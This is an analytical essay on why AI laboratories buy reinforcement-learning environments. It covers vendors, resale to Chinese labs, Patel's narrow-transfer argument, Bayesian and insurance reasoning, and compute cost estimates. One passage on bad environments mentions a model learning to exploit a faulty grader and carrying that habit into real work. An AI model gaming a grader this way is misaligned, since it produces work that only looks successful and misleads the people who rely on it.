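Some of the growth comes from harder tasks or new formats within occupations that laboratories already cover, so a laboratory could spend heavily on it without covering any new occupations. Foody expects tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours, and simulated colleagues that the model has to work with. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees also expected longer tasks.

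### Reuse and loss of value

Copied websites and the records of earlier attempts in them stay useful for later models. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories save those records and use them in "mid-training", a stage of further text training that usually comes before reinforcement learning.

Tasks stop being useful sooner. Wu estimates that the complexity of Halluminate's environments must roughly double every six to eight months to keep them useful for frontier models, or grow by a factor of 2.8 to 4 each year. The added complexity may come from more files, harder reasoning or longer sequences of work. Wu has an obvious interest in persuading customers to keep buying, and Shao reports no measurement behind the estimate. The claim that complexity must keep rising is still credible, because models in published training runs do improve until their tasks are too easy for them.

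ChinaTalk gives another reason why environments lose value. As models improve, a developer may be able to use one to build a slide-making environment instead of buying it from a vendor.

Repeat orders may therefore only replace tasks that have become too easy for a model. An environment can become too easy even for a model that has never trained in it. If the model improved through practice on other tasks, the environment would have lost its value because of transfer. But the improvement could equally come from a better base model or from nearly identical tasks bought elsewhere, and the vendors' accounts don't separate these causes.

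### Resale and Chinese buyers

Founders said that an exclusive sale brings four to five times the price of a non-exclusive one. A vendor with six or more potential buyers therefore earns more by selling to all of them, since copying a finished product costs almost nothing. The vendor should also sell quickly, because the product is losing value. Foody says that Mercor has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in ready-made datasets for sale to multiple customers, and that newer developers generally prefer them to custom work.

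Chinese laboratories also buy in this market. In November 2026 ChinaTalk identified at least nine American data companies that sell to them. It obtained data showing that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge has sold to Moonshot and Z.ai. Chinese laboratories have reportedly asked for the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought, because an American purchase suggests that the product works. Exclusive contracts limit such sales, but a vendor can still use what it learned on one contract to make a better product for the next customer.

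The usual estimate of the trade is about $500 million a year. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, an account of a Forbes investigation in the magazine's Bosnian edition, Forbes BiH, gives that sum as the six largest Chinese laboratories' spending on training data in general. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the figure came from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

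The figures for individual vendors account for only a small part of the estimated $500 million from China. About 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from there, probably around $7 million, or $28 million a year. AfterQuery reportedly makes half of its $100 million in annualised revenue there. Together that is less than $80 million, so Surge, Turing and other vendors would have to earn more than $420 million from China. They may do so, but the total is a rough estimate and the share spent on environments is unknown.

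Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories for Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, heard less enthusiasm for vendors. The news digest bayesiansapien (2026) quotes his report that the data on sale was "relatively poor quality" and that laboratories often found it better to build their own. Researchers spent meaningful time making environments, and larger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba could use in-house labelling teams. Both accounts can be right, since a laboratory may buy ready-made products where they exist and build the rest.

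Kourabi and Patel believe that access to Surge's environments played a huge part in the improvement of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They also attribute advertised gains in making spreadsheets and slides directly to extra reinforcement learning. If they are right, the purchases made the models better at the kinds of work the environments represented. Kourabi and Patel don't compare any model with a version of it trained without the environments, which would be necessary to measure any wider benefit.

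## The argument that the purchases reveal an expectation of narrow transfer

The best-known argument from the laboratories' purchases to their beliefs comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (a different Patel co-wrote the SemiAnalysis report). He wrote *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* against people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years and also expect today's training on graded tasks to help produce it. By AGI he means a system that could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks the two expectations conflict, because a model close to human-like learning would have no use for such training. His argument has four steps:

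1. Laboratories pay to build particular skills into their models, such as navigating a web browser or making a financial model in Excel.
2. Paying for this would be pointless if the models were soon going to pick up such skills by themselves.
3. The laboratories know better than anyone else what their models can learn.
4. So the laboratories expect their models to keep generalising poorly, and they are probably right.

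Patel doesn't state the claim about the laboratories' knowledge. A purchase could reveal a buyer's expectation even if the expectation were wrong, but most readers care about what the models will do, and the purchases are evidence of that only if the buyers are well informed. Patel writes cautiously that the laboratories' actions "hint at a world view" in which models "continue to fare poorly at generalizing and on-the-job learning".

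He supports the argument with two comparisons. First, people don't rehearse every piece of software they might ever need before they start work. Second, people can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. Yet robot developers still have to visit a thousand homes to teach a model to fold laundry. Hardly anyone disputes that present models need far more practice than people do, as both comparisons show, but this doesn't establish what a laboratory expects of its next few models.

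### Two related arguments

Patel drew on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which argues that much of the improvement usually credited to better algorithms comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to larger datasets that resemble the tasks developers measure. He compares paying experts for worked examples and environments to building the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers encoded specialists' knowledge in hand-written rules. He thinks the need for so much of this material implies that models lack the "critical core of learning" that AGI would require.

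Millidge argues from the models' need for the data to a limit in the models, so his argument doesn't depend on what anyone at a laboratory believes. But the comparison with expert systems partly assumes that transfer is narrow. An expert system could apply only the rules it had, whereas a trained model may do better on tasks that no expert wrote down, and how much better is in dispute. Millidge says the argument moved him only "slightly" towards expecting AGI later, and he describes the post as theoretically "just vibes" because he gives no detailed evidence.

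He also suggests tracking laboratories' spending on data firms, and guesses that it grows about as fast as their spending on compute, by a factor of three or four a year. If that guess is right, data's share of the budget is roughly constant, which is poor evidence that models have become more dependent on bought examples.

Reed (2026) goes further than Patel in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He argues that automating AI research wouldn't quickly lead to superintelligence, because models get good at what they practise and a data centre contains few of the problems that matter outside it. His evidence that models improve only where they practise is Mechanize's description of one engineer spending a week on a task built around one observed failure. He writes that this kind of progress comes "one patch at a time", and asks whether developers expect to go on solving week-long problems all the way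 to superintelligence.

The week shows how much work it takes to make a task, but not how far the benefit extends. A textbook writer may spend a week on one mathematics exercise that helps students with hundreds of other problems.

Reed has better evidence in the models' uneven abilities. He points out that they can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar examination but are nowhere near able to practice law, and that they can still lose at tic-tac-toe. Such gaps should be rarer if practice at one kind of reasoning carried over freely to others. But this evidence comes from the models' performance, and it would be just as strong if the laboratories had never bought an environment.

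Reed admits that he may be mischaracterising reinforcement learning, but argues that if it generalised better, the companies would have demonstrated this by now, after well over a year of heavy investment. He was also unimpressed when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Patel's questions on the subject with an analogy to the training of early language models. The lack of a demonstration is some evidence of narrow transfer, since a laboratory with strong evidence of broad transfer could use it to impress investors. It isn't strong evidence, because a convincing demonstration would require the company to disclose what the model had trained on, and laboratories keep that secret whether transfer is narrow or broad.

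### Particular environments and general skills

Every environment has a particular subject, but the skill a model learns in it may be more general. In a spreadsheet task, a model might learn where to find the pivot-table command in Excel. It might also learn to check a total before submitting its work, a habit that would help with a tax return or a legal brief. An outsider who sees only that a laboratory bought a copy of Excel can't tell which of these skills the laboratory hoped to teach.

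Laboratories may also choose the subject of an environment for practical reasons. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that office workflows suit laboratories because such work is both. A laboratory that wanted general skills would still need tasks that a grader can score, and it might as well choose ones that customers pay for.

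In December 2025 Patel took the purchases as a hint that laboratories expected poor generalisation, but by June 2026 he was treating the same activity as a bet on very broad generalisation. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, which he published that month, begins from what he calls the laboratories' big research bet. They are betting that training on millions of gradable tasks in thousands of diverse environments will produce general problem-solving skills, such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

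He still isn't confident that the bet will succeed, and calls it an "open empirical question" whether a trillion dollars' worth of environments would yield a general, human-like intelligence. But if the most prominent proponent of the inference can describe the purchases in both ways, the purchases alone are weak evidence of which description is correct.

The best argument for Patel's earlier reading is how detailed the products are. If laboratories wanted only general habits such as checking one's work, cheap coding tasks should supply them, and nobody would pay fifteen times the price of a simple website copy for a faithful imitation of Slack. The higher price suggests that buyers care about the details of Slack itself, though they may also fear bugs in the cheaper copies. The high prices are therefore some evidence that buyers value product-specific skill, but not that they expect nothing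 more from the training.

### Whether buying would be pointless

Environments can pay for themselves long before a model arrives that can learn the same skills without them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory spends $6 million on accounting environments and that the resulting model earns an extra $1 million in profit each month. The laboratory would lose money only if a model that taught itself accounting came out within six months of the release, so a laboratory that expected such a model in two years should still buy the environments.

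Quarterly contracts suit a laboratory with a short horizon, since it can presumably stop renewing them if its models begin to need the environments less. Patel's own forecast also leaves plenty of time for laboratories to earn a return on the environments. He expects gradual progress in on-the-job learning, which he calls continual learning, and thinks reaching the human level may take another 5 to 10 years.

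Patel could reply that some of the spending looks more permanent. Laboratories are hiring their own data teams and collecting copies of websites that they can reuse for later models, and both make more sense if the need will last for years. This suggests that the laboratories probably don't expect office training to become unnecessary within the next year or so, which is compatible with predicting AGI in 2030.

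In the December essay, Patel answers a different objection, that training a skill into a model once is more efficient than having each copy learn it again for each customer. He agrees for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but argues that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company or even one day. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a standard image-classification problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody will build a separate training pipeline for every such task.

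This is a strong argument that purchased environments can't automate a whole job by themselves, but a much weaker one about what the buyers expect. Excel, browsers and Slack are common tools, so much of what the laboratories buy teaches skills that Patel concedes are sensible to build in.

Frequent new releases can also partly substitute for on-the-job learning. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* predicts that the whole industry will make iterative improvements that feel like continual learning, and distinguishes these from a model changing its own weights after noticing how it failed. A developer that relies on iterative improvements needs new environments for each round.

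One reader takes this idea further in a reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, imagining a laboratory's AI agents noticing which skills they lack, building environments to teach those skills, and training their successors. The group might need a thousand times more data than a person to learn a job, but with tens of thousands of copies gathering that data, it could still learn the job faster. The reader excludes skills such as winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. If a laboratory has such a process in mind, buying environments today is an early, manual version of it and is compatible with expecting rapid progress.

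Patel gives his best answer to this in his June essay. He argues that the most valuable information, such as how an organisation fits together and what usually goes wrong there, appears only when a model is working in that organisation, and that a shared training run cannot include all of it. He may well be right, but this limitation would apply however well skills transferred between environments.

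### Automated researchers and PowerPoint

Some of the people Patel argues with have a more specific defence of short timelines. They say that laboratories are using clumsy training methods to create a superhuman AI researcher, and that millions of copies of it will then discover how to learn efficiently from experience. Patel calls this researcher "automated Ilya", after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

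The research organisation Forethought gives a reason to doubt this in a 2026 essay on data bottlenecks. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero, the learning algorithm, mastered both games. A system that generalises badly could therefore discover an algorithm that learns well, just as an engineer can design a car that moves faster than the engineer can run. The reader who replied to Patel similarly argues that if continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, automated coding and analysis could compress the last 5 to 15 of those years into one to three.

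Patel's second reply is that a laboratory doesn't need to teach a model a consultant's skill with PowerPoint in order to automate AI research. If laboratories expected automated researchers to solve learning soon, he argues, they would have little reason to train models to make slides. This is a problem for anyone who claims that every purchase serves the automation of research. But a laboratory can pursue research automation and sell office software at the same time, and the sales help pay for the research. Forethought also expects some training for AI research to teach more general abilities, including computer use and staying coherent over long tasks. Office environments might contribute to those abilities, although making slides would be an odd first choice for teaching them.

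Forethought judges that generalisation from reinforcement learning "still seems to be fairly limited", and warns that if this continues, automating AI research may require environments for most parts of a researcher's work. So one can be pessimistic about transfer and still take the possibility of rapid acceleration seriously, a combination that Patel treats as confused in his essay.

### What the buyers know

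Laboratories can measure present transfer far better than outsiders can, because they know what their models trained on and can compare a model that practised in an environment with one that didn't. They have much less of an advantage in predicting whether ten times as many environments would change the result. The reader who replied to Patel suggests that enough varied environments might do for agency (acting sensibly in new situations) what pretraining on text did for common-sense knowledge. If that happens only at a scale nobody has reached, the laboratories haven't seen it either.

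The people who choose environments may also have a different forecast from those who run the company. Research teams drive the purchases at some laboratories, such as Google DeepMind. A team responsible for the next model's work with spreadsheets needs an improvement within months, so it would ask for spreadsheet tasks whatever the chief executive expected to happen by 2030. Some Chinese laboratories copy other buyers, so their purchases show little independent knowledge of transfer.

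In Patel's defence, Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed the billion-dollar figure themselves. Leaders who thought their models were about to master office work without practice would presumably object to spending that much. Heavy spending therefore probably rules out extreme optimism among the leaders, but not moderate optimism, because to approve the budget they need only believe that the environments are worth more than they cost.

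### From weak on-the-job learning to narrow transfer

The laboratories could expect models to learn poorly on the job without expecting narrow transfer, since a model can have either weakness without the other. Patel mentions "generalizing and on-the-job learning" together in December, but most of his examples concern on-the-job learning. The macrophage example is about picking up one laboratory's habits, and is little evidence of whether training on spreadsheets helps with databases.

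In his June essay, Patel gives a reason to connect the two. A single job produces little data, so learning on the job requires high sample efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from few examples. Forethought adds that weak sample efficiency and weak generalisation are probably "intertwined", since both leave a model poor at tasks for which it has little data. If so, a laboratory that expects one weakness should consider the other more likely.

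The connection is plausible, but it supports the December argument less than it seems to. Models already learn within a session, from instructions and from their own mistakes, without any change to their weights. Optimists think varied training strengthens this ability, and that with enough working memory a model could fit six months of office experience into one long session. On that view, training in environments would produce broad transfer, which would in turn produce a form of on-the-job learning.

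Patel doubts that transfer reaches so far. He cites Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones (the context is the text a model can consult at one time). He takes this as a hint that short tasks don't prepare a model for long ones, but concedes that he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, since a model that struggles with a very long text because it has never handled one can still apply what it learned about contracts to invoices.

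Patel's observation about computer use bears on transfer more directly than any budget does. Many computer tasks are easy to grade, since a program can check whether an order went through, yet he wrote in June that progress in computer use had been much slower than in coding. He thinks a major reason is that a developer can run a thousand attempts on identical copies of a code repository but can't do the same on Amazon's real website. If practice at coding transferred strongly to using websites, the lack of copied websites should have mattered less. Patel mentions other possible causes, including the scarcity of good visual data and the amount of context that video uses, so the slow progress isn't clear evidence of narrow transfer.

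### How much the purchases should change a forecast

An observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the first hypothesis against the second after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

The following example uses invented numbers to compare three hypotheses: transfer stays narrow however much a laboratory trains, it becomes broad once training is varied enough, or it is already broad. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before one learns of the purchases, and the posterior is its probability afterwards.

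| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of heavy buying | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer stays narrow | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.45 |
| Transfer becomes broad with varied training | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.40 |
| Transfer is already broad | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.15 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.667, gives the posteriors. Heavy buying is three times as probable if transfer stays narrow as if it is already broad, so it clearly counts against the latter. The likelihood ratio between "stays narrow" and "becomes broad with varied training" is only 0.9 to 0.8, or 1.125, so someone who began with even odds between those two would end at about 53% to 47%.

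In the December dilemma, Patel leaves out the possibility that varied training makes transfer broad. Patel considers only whether models will soon stop needing special preparation or will continue to need it, and the purchases do favour the second option. But a laboratory that expects varied training to produce broad transfer has nearly as much reason to buy environments as one that no longer expects broad transfer at all. In the June essay, Patel attributes roughly the first of these expectations to the laboratories.

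A lack of buying would have been more informative. In the example, the probabilities of light buying are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, which are also the posteriors if the priors are equal. If laboratories with ample money had declined to buy environments, there would have been good reason to think that transfer was already broad.

Laboratories watch and copy each other, so a second laboratory's purchase adds less evidence than an independent decision would. If two laboratories did decide independently, one would multiply by each probability twice, and the posteriors would become about 0.53, 0.42 and 0.06. The hypothesis that transfer is already broad would then be very unlikely, while the other two would remain close in probability.

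The example also depends on the laboratories knowing something about how well skills transfer. If they had no idea, they would be equally likely to buy under all three hypotheses, and their purchases would leave the priors unchanged.

### Motives and beliefs

A laboratory may buy environments as insurance, to target benchmarks, or for both reasons, whether it expects narrow or broad transfer. Discussions of the spending often wrongly present these two motives and two expectations as four competing explanations.

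A laboratory might think that broad transfer is 70% likely and still buy accounting environments in case transfer is narrow. Another might be sure that transfer is narrow but buy environments that resemble a published test because customers compare scores. Sutskever suggests that researchers take their ideas for environments from evaluations, which is a claim about motive and so doesn't contradict Patel's claim about belief. Millidge makes both kinds of claim. He thinks models lack a core ability to learn, and he says that "high quality" data means data suited to the tasks developers care about, which he cynically equates with their evaluations.

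Such motives make buying more likely even when the buyer is optimistic about transfer. Suppose they raise the probability of heavy buying from 0.3 to 0.7 if transfer is already broad, but leave it at 0.9 if transfer stays narrow and 0.8 if transfer becomes broad with variety. The posteriors are then about 0.38 for transfer that stays narrow, 0.33 for transfer that becomes broad with variety, and 0.29 for transfer that is already broad, all close to the prior of one-third.

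## Environments as cheap insurance

A laboratory that doesn't know how broadly skills transfer can still buy environments as insurance, provided they cost little compared with its compute bill and the revenue at stake. If transfer proves broad, the laboratory has wasted some money, but if transfer proves narrow, it has avoided releasing a model that can't do work its customers want. This is one way out of the dilemma in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, in which training particular skills is either pointless or a sign that human-level AI is far off.

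### The billion dollars in proportion

Barber and Denain set the $1 billion that Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed against a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. The first sum is about 5% of the second. The comparison mixes two companies, but Barber and Denain expect compute to dwarf environments even after allowing for Anthropic's smaller size. (The similar audited figure from The Energy Mag covers all of OpenAI's research and development costs in 2025.)

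Environments look even cheaper next to OpenAI's later spending plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* puts model training at $32 billion in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027, citing internal documents seen by The Information. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified to $50 billion in computing spending for 2026, which presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

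A comparison using Anthropic's own accounts is fairer. The compute figures below are Tom's Hardware's minimum estimates for training, research and internal use of Claude. The revenue figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. All four amounts are scaled to a full year.

| Anthropic's compute or revenue | Annualised amount | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute, first half of 2025 | $2.4 billion | 42% |
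| Research compute, first half of 2026 | $11.9 billion | 8% |
| Revenue, second half of 2025 | $6.9 billion | 15% |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $46 billion | 2% |

Revenue was rising so fast that the rate at the very end of 2025 was almost certainly above $6.9 billion. It kept rising after mid-2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, or $67 billion annualised.

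It was therefore much less obvious that environments were cheap in September 2025, when the billion-dollar figure surfaced, than a year later. Anthropic's leaders had some warning of the change, since the company buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. They must have known roughly how much would arrive in 2026, but they couldn't have known what customers would pay for it.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At that margin, $1 billion spent on environments would pay for itself if it raised annual revenue by about $1.5 billion, or 3% of the second-quarter rate. A year earlier the company kept 2 cents, so no plausible increase in sales would have covered the cost right away.

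Comparing spending on environments with total research compute may also make environments look too cheap. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, written around the time of OpenAI's o3 model, describes laboratories' spending on RL as generally small, especially compared with pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. If RL takes a quarter of a laboratory's research compute, environments cost four times as much relative to the compute that uses them as they do relative to the total.

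### Compute for a single task

Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize calculated the often-repeated figure of $2,400 of training compute per task. They start from the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output (a token is a word or part of a word). They treat this price as the cost of training compute because a developer could have sold the same computing time to customers. If a rollout uses 500,000 tokens, it costs $7.50. A group of 64 rollouts, the size DeepSeek used for R1, costs $480, and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400.

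The 500,000 tokens were a forecast. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated that frontier tasks averaged around 100,000 tokens, which gives a lifetime cost of about $500. They reached 500,000 by extending a trend observed by Epoch AI, in which transcripts grew fivefold each year. Barber and Denain cite the $2,400 as what laboratories spend now, although it is based on that forecast.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gives a lower estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. He guesses that a long rollout on a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 and that a laboratory might run 100 to 1,000 rollouts per task, so the compute for one task would cost $10 to $1,000.

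| Estimate | Cost per rollout | Rollouts | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, August 2025 | $1.50 | 320 | $480 |
| Erdil and colleagues, one year ahead | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| Greenblatt, low | $0.10 | 100 | $10 |
| Greenblatt, high | $1 | 1,000 | $1,000 |

In the comments on the essay, JS Denain, who later co-wrote the Epoch AI interviews, asked Greenblatt about the difference. He pointed out that they roughly agreed on the number of rollouts, since five runs of 64 make 320. They disagreed about the cost of each one, and Denain didn't think 500,000 tokens was especially high, because hard software tasks often take millions.

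Greenblatt replied that laboratories also train on many smaller tasks, often without much reasoning text. He added that customers could easily pay three times what the compute costs the company. He agreed that this closes a decent part of the gap for the hardest software tasks.

With the markup removed, a million tokens cost $5, and Greenblatt's $0.10 to $1 buys 20,000 to 200,000 tokens. According to Mechanize, frontier tasks in August 2025 fell in the middle of that range. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how long the average task would soon become, and little about training at the time. At the lower price, even the forecast drops to $800 per task, which is within Greenblatt's range.

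Whether to remove the markup depends on what else the laboratory would do with its computers. According to Anthropic's share filing, customer demand consistently exceeds the available compute. A company in that position gives up a sale whenever it runs another rollout, so the price customers pay is the better measure of what the rollout costs.

One reader on the site of Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, thought his estimate was ten or a hundred times too low. The reader assumed 100 training steps with about 100 rollouts each, or 10,000 in all. That total is reasonable for a copied application with hundreds of tasks, but much too high for one task, because each training step normally uses many tasks.

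Greenblatt wrote in his essay that it is reasonable to spend about as much on an environment as on the compute to train in it, within a factor of ten. But in the comments, he predicted that laboratories would spend about ten times less on environments than on RL compute, because they already have an industrial process for buying more compute and nothing similar for environments. By that ratio, a $1 billion environment budget would correspond to $10 billion of RL compute. That is most of what Anthropic was spending on research compute of all kinds in early 2026, so a budget of a few hundred million dollars would fit the ratio better.

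### When buying pays

A simple rule captures the insurance argument. Let *V* be the value of a skill to the laboratory, *c* the cost of training it directly, and *t* the share of *V* that transfer from other training would supply anyway. Buying adds only the part that transfer wouldn't supply, so the laboratory should buy if

(1 − *t*)*V* > *c*.

Suppose a skill is worth $10 million and a faithful copy of the software needed to train it costs $300,000, the reported price for a copy of a product like Slack. Buying the copy is worthwhile unless *t*, the share of the skill that transfer would supply anyway, is above 0.97. If a laboratory expects *t* to be 0.9, the copy still adds $1 million of expected value, for a net gain of $700,000.

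The same arithmetic works when the laboratory is unsure what *t* is, because only the expected value of *t* matters. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 90% chance that transfer will supply the whole skill and a 10% chance that it will supply none of it. The expected loss from not buying the environment is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million, and the environment costs $300,000. People buy ordinary insurance because they dislike risk, even though it usually costs more than their expected loss. The environment costs less than the expected loss, so even a laboratory that doesn't mind risk should buy it.

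Ten million dollars is a modest estimate of what an office skill is worth to a company of Anthropic's size. About 250 organisations each spend $10 million or more a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. At a margin of 66 cents on the dollar, a skill that kept two of them from leaving would be worth over $13 million in a year.

But the $300,000 covers only the software. If the laboratory adds 300 tasks at $1,000 each, it pays another $300,000, and the compute to train on them costs $720,000 at Mechanize's $2,400 per task. This brings the full cost to $1.32 million and lowers the threshold for *t* from 0.97 to about 0.87. With Greenblatt's range for compute, the threshold would be between 0.91 and 0.94. Buying still makes sense, though a laboratory very optimistic about transfer could now reasonably decline.

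### Why the volume still matters

The rule explains why a laboratory that expects a lot of transfer would buy some environments, but not why it would buy an arbitrarily large number. If an environment costs $300,000, a laboratory that expects *t* to be 0.5 should buy one only for a skill worth more than $600,000. If it expects *t* to be 0.9, the minimum rises to $3 million. Fewer skills are worth that much, so a laboratory that expects more transfer should buy fewer environments.

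How much expected transfer reduces spending depends on how many skills there are at each value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 skills are worth more than $300,000 each to a laboratory, 500 of them more than $600,000 and 100 more than $3 million. If environments cost $300,000 each, a laboratory that expected no transfer would buy 1,000 of them for $300 million. It would buy 500 for $150 million if it expected *t* to be 0.5, and 100 for $30 million if it expected 0.9. If everything else were equal, this tenfold difference in spending would be useful evidence of how much transfer the laboratory expected.

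Other things have not been equal, because Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. If a laboratory's sales grow until each skill is worth five times as much, the laboratory with a *t* of 0.9 will buy 500 environments, as many as the one with a *t* of 0.5 would have bought before the growth. Anthropic's purchases could therefore have multiplied over that year even if its researchers had become more hopeful about transfer.

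The rule also roughly limits how much transfer a buyer spending $1 billion could expect. If *t* averages 0.9, spending that much is justified only if the skills are worth at least $10 billion in total. That was more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second half of 2025, so leaders who seriously intended to spend the full sum must have expected either rapid growth or much less transfer. By mid-2026, $10 billion was about a third of what the company would keep in a year after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. A budget of $50 million, which is closer to the low estimates of what Anthropic actually paid vendors, requires only $500 million of skills at the same *t*, so it rules out very few views about transfer.

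Greenblatt reached a similar budget by a cruder method. He thought it "non-crazy" for an AI company to put 5% of its spending into environments, and guessed that OpenAI would spend about $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion. That makes $1.5 billion for OpenAI's environments but only $300 million for Anthropic's. OpenAI's audited total was about $34 billion, close to his guess. Anthropic's operating costs were about twice what he expected, but 5% of that is still only about $630 million.

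### Bad environments and scarce staff

Unlike an insurance policy that never pays out, which costs only its premium, a bad environment can cost much more than its price, because the laboratory also pays for the compute used to train on it. In the example above, the compute for 300 tasks cost more than twice as much as the copied software, and all of that compute would be wasted if the copy were too buggy to teach anything, as many copied websites reportedly are. A bad environment can also make the model worse if the model learns to exploit a faulty grader and carries the habit into real work.

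Erdil and colleagues conclude that laboratories should pay more for each task. If the compute for a task costs $2,400, they argue, it makes little sense to save money on a $100 task that yields a poor training signal. They predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. Mechanize sells expensive tasks and so benefits from this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. The two budgets should rise together because each input is worth more when the other is good. This doesn't show that they should be equal, and it is compatible with Greenblatt's ratio of one to ten. The prices Barber and Denain heard were mostly $200 to $2,000, a range that includes the $500 that Erdil and colleagues considered the sensible minimum in 2025 but falls below the few thousand dollars they predicted.

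Staff limit a laboratory's purchases more than money does. Vendors already struggle to check their experts' work, and a laboratory needs its own people to judge each delivery. If those people can review only 20 environments a quarter, the laboratory can't buy everything that passes the rule and has to choose the environments with the largest gain.

Because of this shortage, a laboratory's choice of environments reveals more than its total spending on them. Suppose two skills are each worth $10 million, and transfer would supply 90% of one and 50% of the other. Environments that supplied the rest would add $1 million of value for the first skill and $5 million for the second. At $300,000 each, both would be worth buying, but a busy team would choose the second. A laboratory's purchases may therefore show where it expects its other training to help least, even if it expects that training to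 help a lot overall. An outsider would need to know what each skill is worth to the laboratory to interpret its purchases this way.

### Better environments and the pace of progress

Greenblatt's essay argues against expecting better environments to produce a sudden jump in what models can do. A laboratory that expected such a jump, on the grounds that environments have mostly been bad, would have a much stronger reason to buy them than insurance. He thinks better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend includes their effect. In his view, steady progress is the sum of many advances that each look dramatic to the people working on them, and the pace would fall without new ones.

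One objection is that companies have only recently begun to take the quality of environments seriously. Greenblatt answers that the people and money must come from some other project that was probably almost as useful, so the shift adds less than it appears to. Another objection is that models will soon build good environments by themselves. He expects them to help people build mediocre ones first, so the gain would come gradually. He thinks methods of making environments will improve, perhaps contributing more than higher spending does, but that these improvements will be less useful for models several years later than other algorithmic advances.

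His argument rests on judgement more than measurement, since nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of the earlier progress came from environments. He also accepts that a breakthrough could break the trend. If he is broadly right, though, a laboratory has to keep improving its environments just to keep pace with its competitors, and growing spending on them is not evidence that a leap is imminent or that earlier training failed to generalise.

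### Purchases that would count against the insurance reading

Exclusive contracts are somewhat hard to explain as insurance. A laboratory that only wants to protect itself against gaps in its own model gains nothing from keeping an environment away from others. Unless it also wants to hide its plans, it has no reason to pay extra for exclusivity, which would raise the price of the $300,000 copy to between $1.2 million and $1.5 million. Nobody has published how common exclusive purchases are.

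A rising share of the budget would be more damaging to the insurance argument, which depends on environments staying cheap. They should remain much cheaper than compute if compute spending grows as planned. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030, or over $100 billion a year. If spending on environments nevertheless grew to a third of spending on RL compute, it would be hard to call it a small precaution.

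The kind of environment matters too. *Don't build an RL environment startup*, a blog post, lists existing copies of DoorDash, Amazon, Linear and Bass Pro Shops. It argues that if RL generalises at all, "clicking on websites" will stop being enough and vendors will have to build something like a high-fidelity simulator of heart surgery. A laboratory buying insurance should stop paying for simple shopping sites once its model can use one it has never practised on. If it kept ordering near-identical sites after good results on held-out ones, that would suggest it saw little transfer even between similar sites or wanted the copies for some other purpose.

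OpenAI's purchase of hundreds of copied websites for ChatGPT Agent comes closest to this pattern. But each copy cost only about $20,000, so a buyer who expected *t* to be 0.95 would need each site to be worth just $400,000, before the cost of tasks and compute. A popular travel site could easily be worth that much to OpenAI, but the fiftieth small shop probably wouldn't be. There is no public list of the sites to show which kind OpenAI mostly bought.

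## Benchmarks and customers as the reason for buying

A laboratory that keeps buying similar environments may be preparing its next model for a published test. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, suggested this in November 2025 on Patel's podcast, in the episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was trying to explain why models do so well on hard evaluations while their economic impact lags far behind. To illustrate the gap, he described a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

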